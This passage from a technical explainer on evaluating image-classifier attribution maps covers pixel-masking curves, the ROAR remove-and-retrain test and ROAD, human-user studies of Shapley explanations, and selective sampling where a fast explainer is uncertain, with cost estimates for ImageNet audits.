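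The curves test only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves them unchanged. They also depend on how the test hides pixels. *What Helps—and What Hurts* leaves ViT Shapley out of its main comparison because the method scored only 0.294 on Imagenette, although it was the best overall in its developers' own tests. The results may differ because ViT Shapley explains a model trained to handle missing patches, while the Imagenette test sets patches to zero.

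*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also objects that the curves show only whether the highlighted pixels control the output. The network may reach the same output on a masked copy through different internal computations than it used on the original image.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Masked images are often so unlike the training images that the classifier fails on them whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the input with the average colour. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly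 because they were unlike its training images.

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the removed pixels were important, the new network's accuracy should drop sharply. For each pixel ranking they evaluated, the researchers removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks at each level.

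On three image datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. SmoothGrad did no better, although it averaged 15 maps. Squaring the 15 maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, ranked pixels far better than random choice. Even squaring a single map did slightly better than random, so part of the problem may be that a signed ranking puts strong negative evidence last.

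Testing one attribution method with ROAR requires training 25 networks. If training makes 90 passes through ImageNet and each step counts as three evaluations, each network takes four days at the assumed rate, so all 25 take 100 days. The random ranking takes another 100 days, and computing the attributions takes extra time.

ROAR also tests a new network, while the attributions explain the original one. Suppose a classifier recognises trucks by a watermark and its attributions correctly show this. Once the watermark is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the truck itself, so accuracy hardly changes and the correct attributions score badly. The new network can also learn the class from the outline of the removed area, which distorts the score. ROAR is better suited to comparing methods in research than to checking the maps for one classifier.

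ROAD is a compromise that saves computation by not retraining the classifier. It fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours. *H-Sets* (2026) uses it because ordinary masking shifts the images away from the training data and ROAR requires compute-intensive retraining. The blended images look less artificial, but the classifier may still not treat them as normal photographs. Tests with randomised weights and planted watermarks avoid some of these problems because the tester knows in advance how a correct map should behave.

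### Testing with human users

A map can do well on these tests without helping anyone. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared standard measures with people's decisions on tabular data, mainly about financial risk. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. They saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight kinds of Shapley value. Explainer networks computed all eight kinds, which differed in how they filled in hidden features.

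None of the eight kinds of explanation reliably made people's decisions more accurate, but several made people more confident. For example, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% greater with values that fit the visible features than without an explanation. People who become more confident without becoming more accurate can end up accepting a model's mistakes.

The standard measures did not predict which explanations people would find clear. The zero baseline had the best exclusion score but clearly the worst rating for clarity. The version with the best inclusion score was also rated below average. Sparse explanations, which concentrate the scores on a few features, were associated with lower confidence.

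Errors by the explainer networks may account for some of the differences between versions. The networks agreed with Kernel SHAP on the most important feature in 90% of cases for the zero baseline, but in only 53% for one of the counterfactual versions. The results may also differ for images. The participants judged individual cases, which is a different task from clustering a million maps to find a watermark. A better test of maps used that way is whether they lead to faults that the user can confirm by editing the images.

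### Sampling only where the explainer is likely wrong

An audit estimates how often an explainer is wrong, but it does not identify the bad maps among the million images outside the sample. *Selective Explanations*, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, presents a method that tries to find those maps and use sampling only on them. The method gives each input an uncertainty score, keeps the explainer's output where the score is low, and combines it with a sampled estimate where the score is high.

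The researchers tested two ways to measure uncertainty. The first trains 20 explainers that differ only in their random seeds and measures how much their scores vary. Running all 20 on every ImageNet image would take seven hours, on top of training. The second trains one small network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's scores and a sampled estimate. This takes much less computing, but the difference includes sampling noise, so the network may flag images whose scores are hard to estimate by sampling, even when the explainer is right.

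The combined estimate is

$$\lambda \times \text{explainer's scores} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{sampled scores} .$$

If the explainer's squared error is e² and the sampled scores are unbiased with variance τ², the combined estimate has the smallest expected squared error when the explainer's weight is λ = τ²/(e² + τ²). If e² is 0.3 and τ² is 0.1, λ is 0.25 and the expected squared error is 0.075, lower than that of either estimate alone. The true errors are unknown, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues group inputs with similar uncertainty and fit λ for each group, using a second sampled estimate as the target.

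The tests covered two tabular datasets and two text classifiers, with 4,000 inputs from each. Computing the references for each text dataset took 19 to 20 hours on an A100, with 8,192 evaluations per input. The table shows how well the uncertainty score separated good explanations from bad ones.

| Dataset | Squared error, all inputs | Squared error, most trusted half |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.014 | 0.003 |
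| News | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

On the text datasets, the small network picked out the bad explanations almost as well as a ranking by the true errors. Resampling the 20% most uncertain Yelp reviews with 12 random orders raised the rank correlation from 0.2 to more than 0.3. On the news and toxic-text data, the sampled scores were less accurate than the explainer's, so replacing the explainer's scores with them increased the error, while combining the two reduced it.

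#### Choosing the threshold

The budget determines the threshold. If a share α of the images keep the explainer's scores and the others get n masked copies each, the average is 1 + (1 − α)n evaluations per image. To keep this average within a budget of N, α must be at least (n + 1 − N)/n. The program computes uncertainty scores on a separate calibration set and sets the threshold so that a share α of them are at or below it. With 2,440 copies for each uncertain image, ImageNet would take the following times, not counting training.

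| Share of images sampled | Average evaluations per image | Time for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 9 hours |
| 10% | 245 | 3.6 days |
| 20% | 489 | 7.3 days |
| 50% | 1,221 | 18 days |

The auditor can also choose the threshold based on the accuracy required. After sorting the audit images by uncertainty, the auditor finds the largest share whose average error is acceptable and samples the rest. If a tenth of the images account for most of the error, 3.6 days of sampling may be enough, but if the error is spread evenly, a better explainer would help more.

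Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test image classifiers. Their detectors are trained on the same kind of data as the explainer, so both may fail on a pattern that was rare in training. Twenty explainers trained on images without a certain watermark may all fail to highlight it and still produce similar attributions. The audit should therefore include some images whose attributions the detector rates as reliable.

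### Signs of failure

A low average error can hide large errors on rare images. Suppose one image in a thousand has a watermark, and the explainer's squared error is 100 times larger on those images. The average rises by only 10%, which a sample of 100 images would not reveal. If clustering or a user's report has already turned up a few such images, they need a separate audit.

Fast attributions can also be wrong for images unlike the training data. An explainer trained on daylight photographs will still return a plausible map for a picture taken at night. A growing share of images above the uncertainty threshold is one warning sign, but a new source of images needs a new audit sample even if that share stays level.

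It is easy to check whether the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). Sarpong and Commey list this check as a measure of faithfulness, but note that methods with the correct sum built in pass it automatically. If an explainer uses FastSHAP's correction, the program should record how far off the sum is before correcting it. As with Integrated Gradients, a correct sum does not prove that the individual scores are right.

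The same check can detect an explainer trained on an older version of the classifier, which is probably the cause if the uncorrected gaps suddenly widen after an update. But the gaps may stay small if the new classifier computes similar logits in a different way, so it is safer to store an identifier for the classifier's exact weights with every explainer and every set of maps. The program can then block an explainer from running on a classifier with a different identifier.
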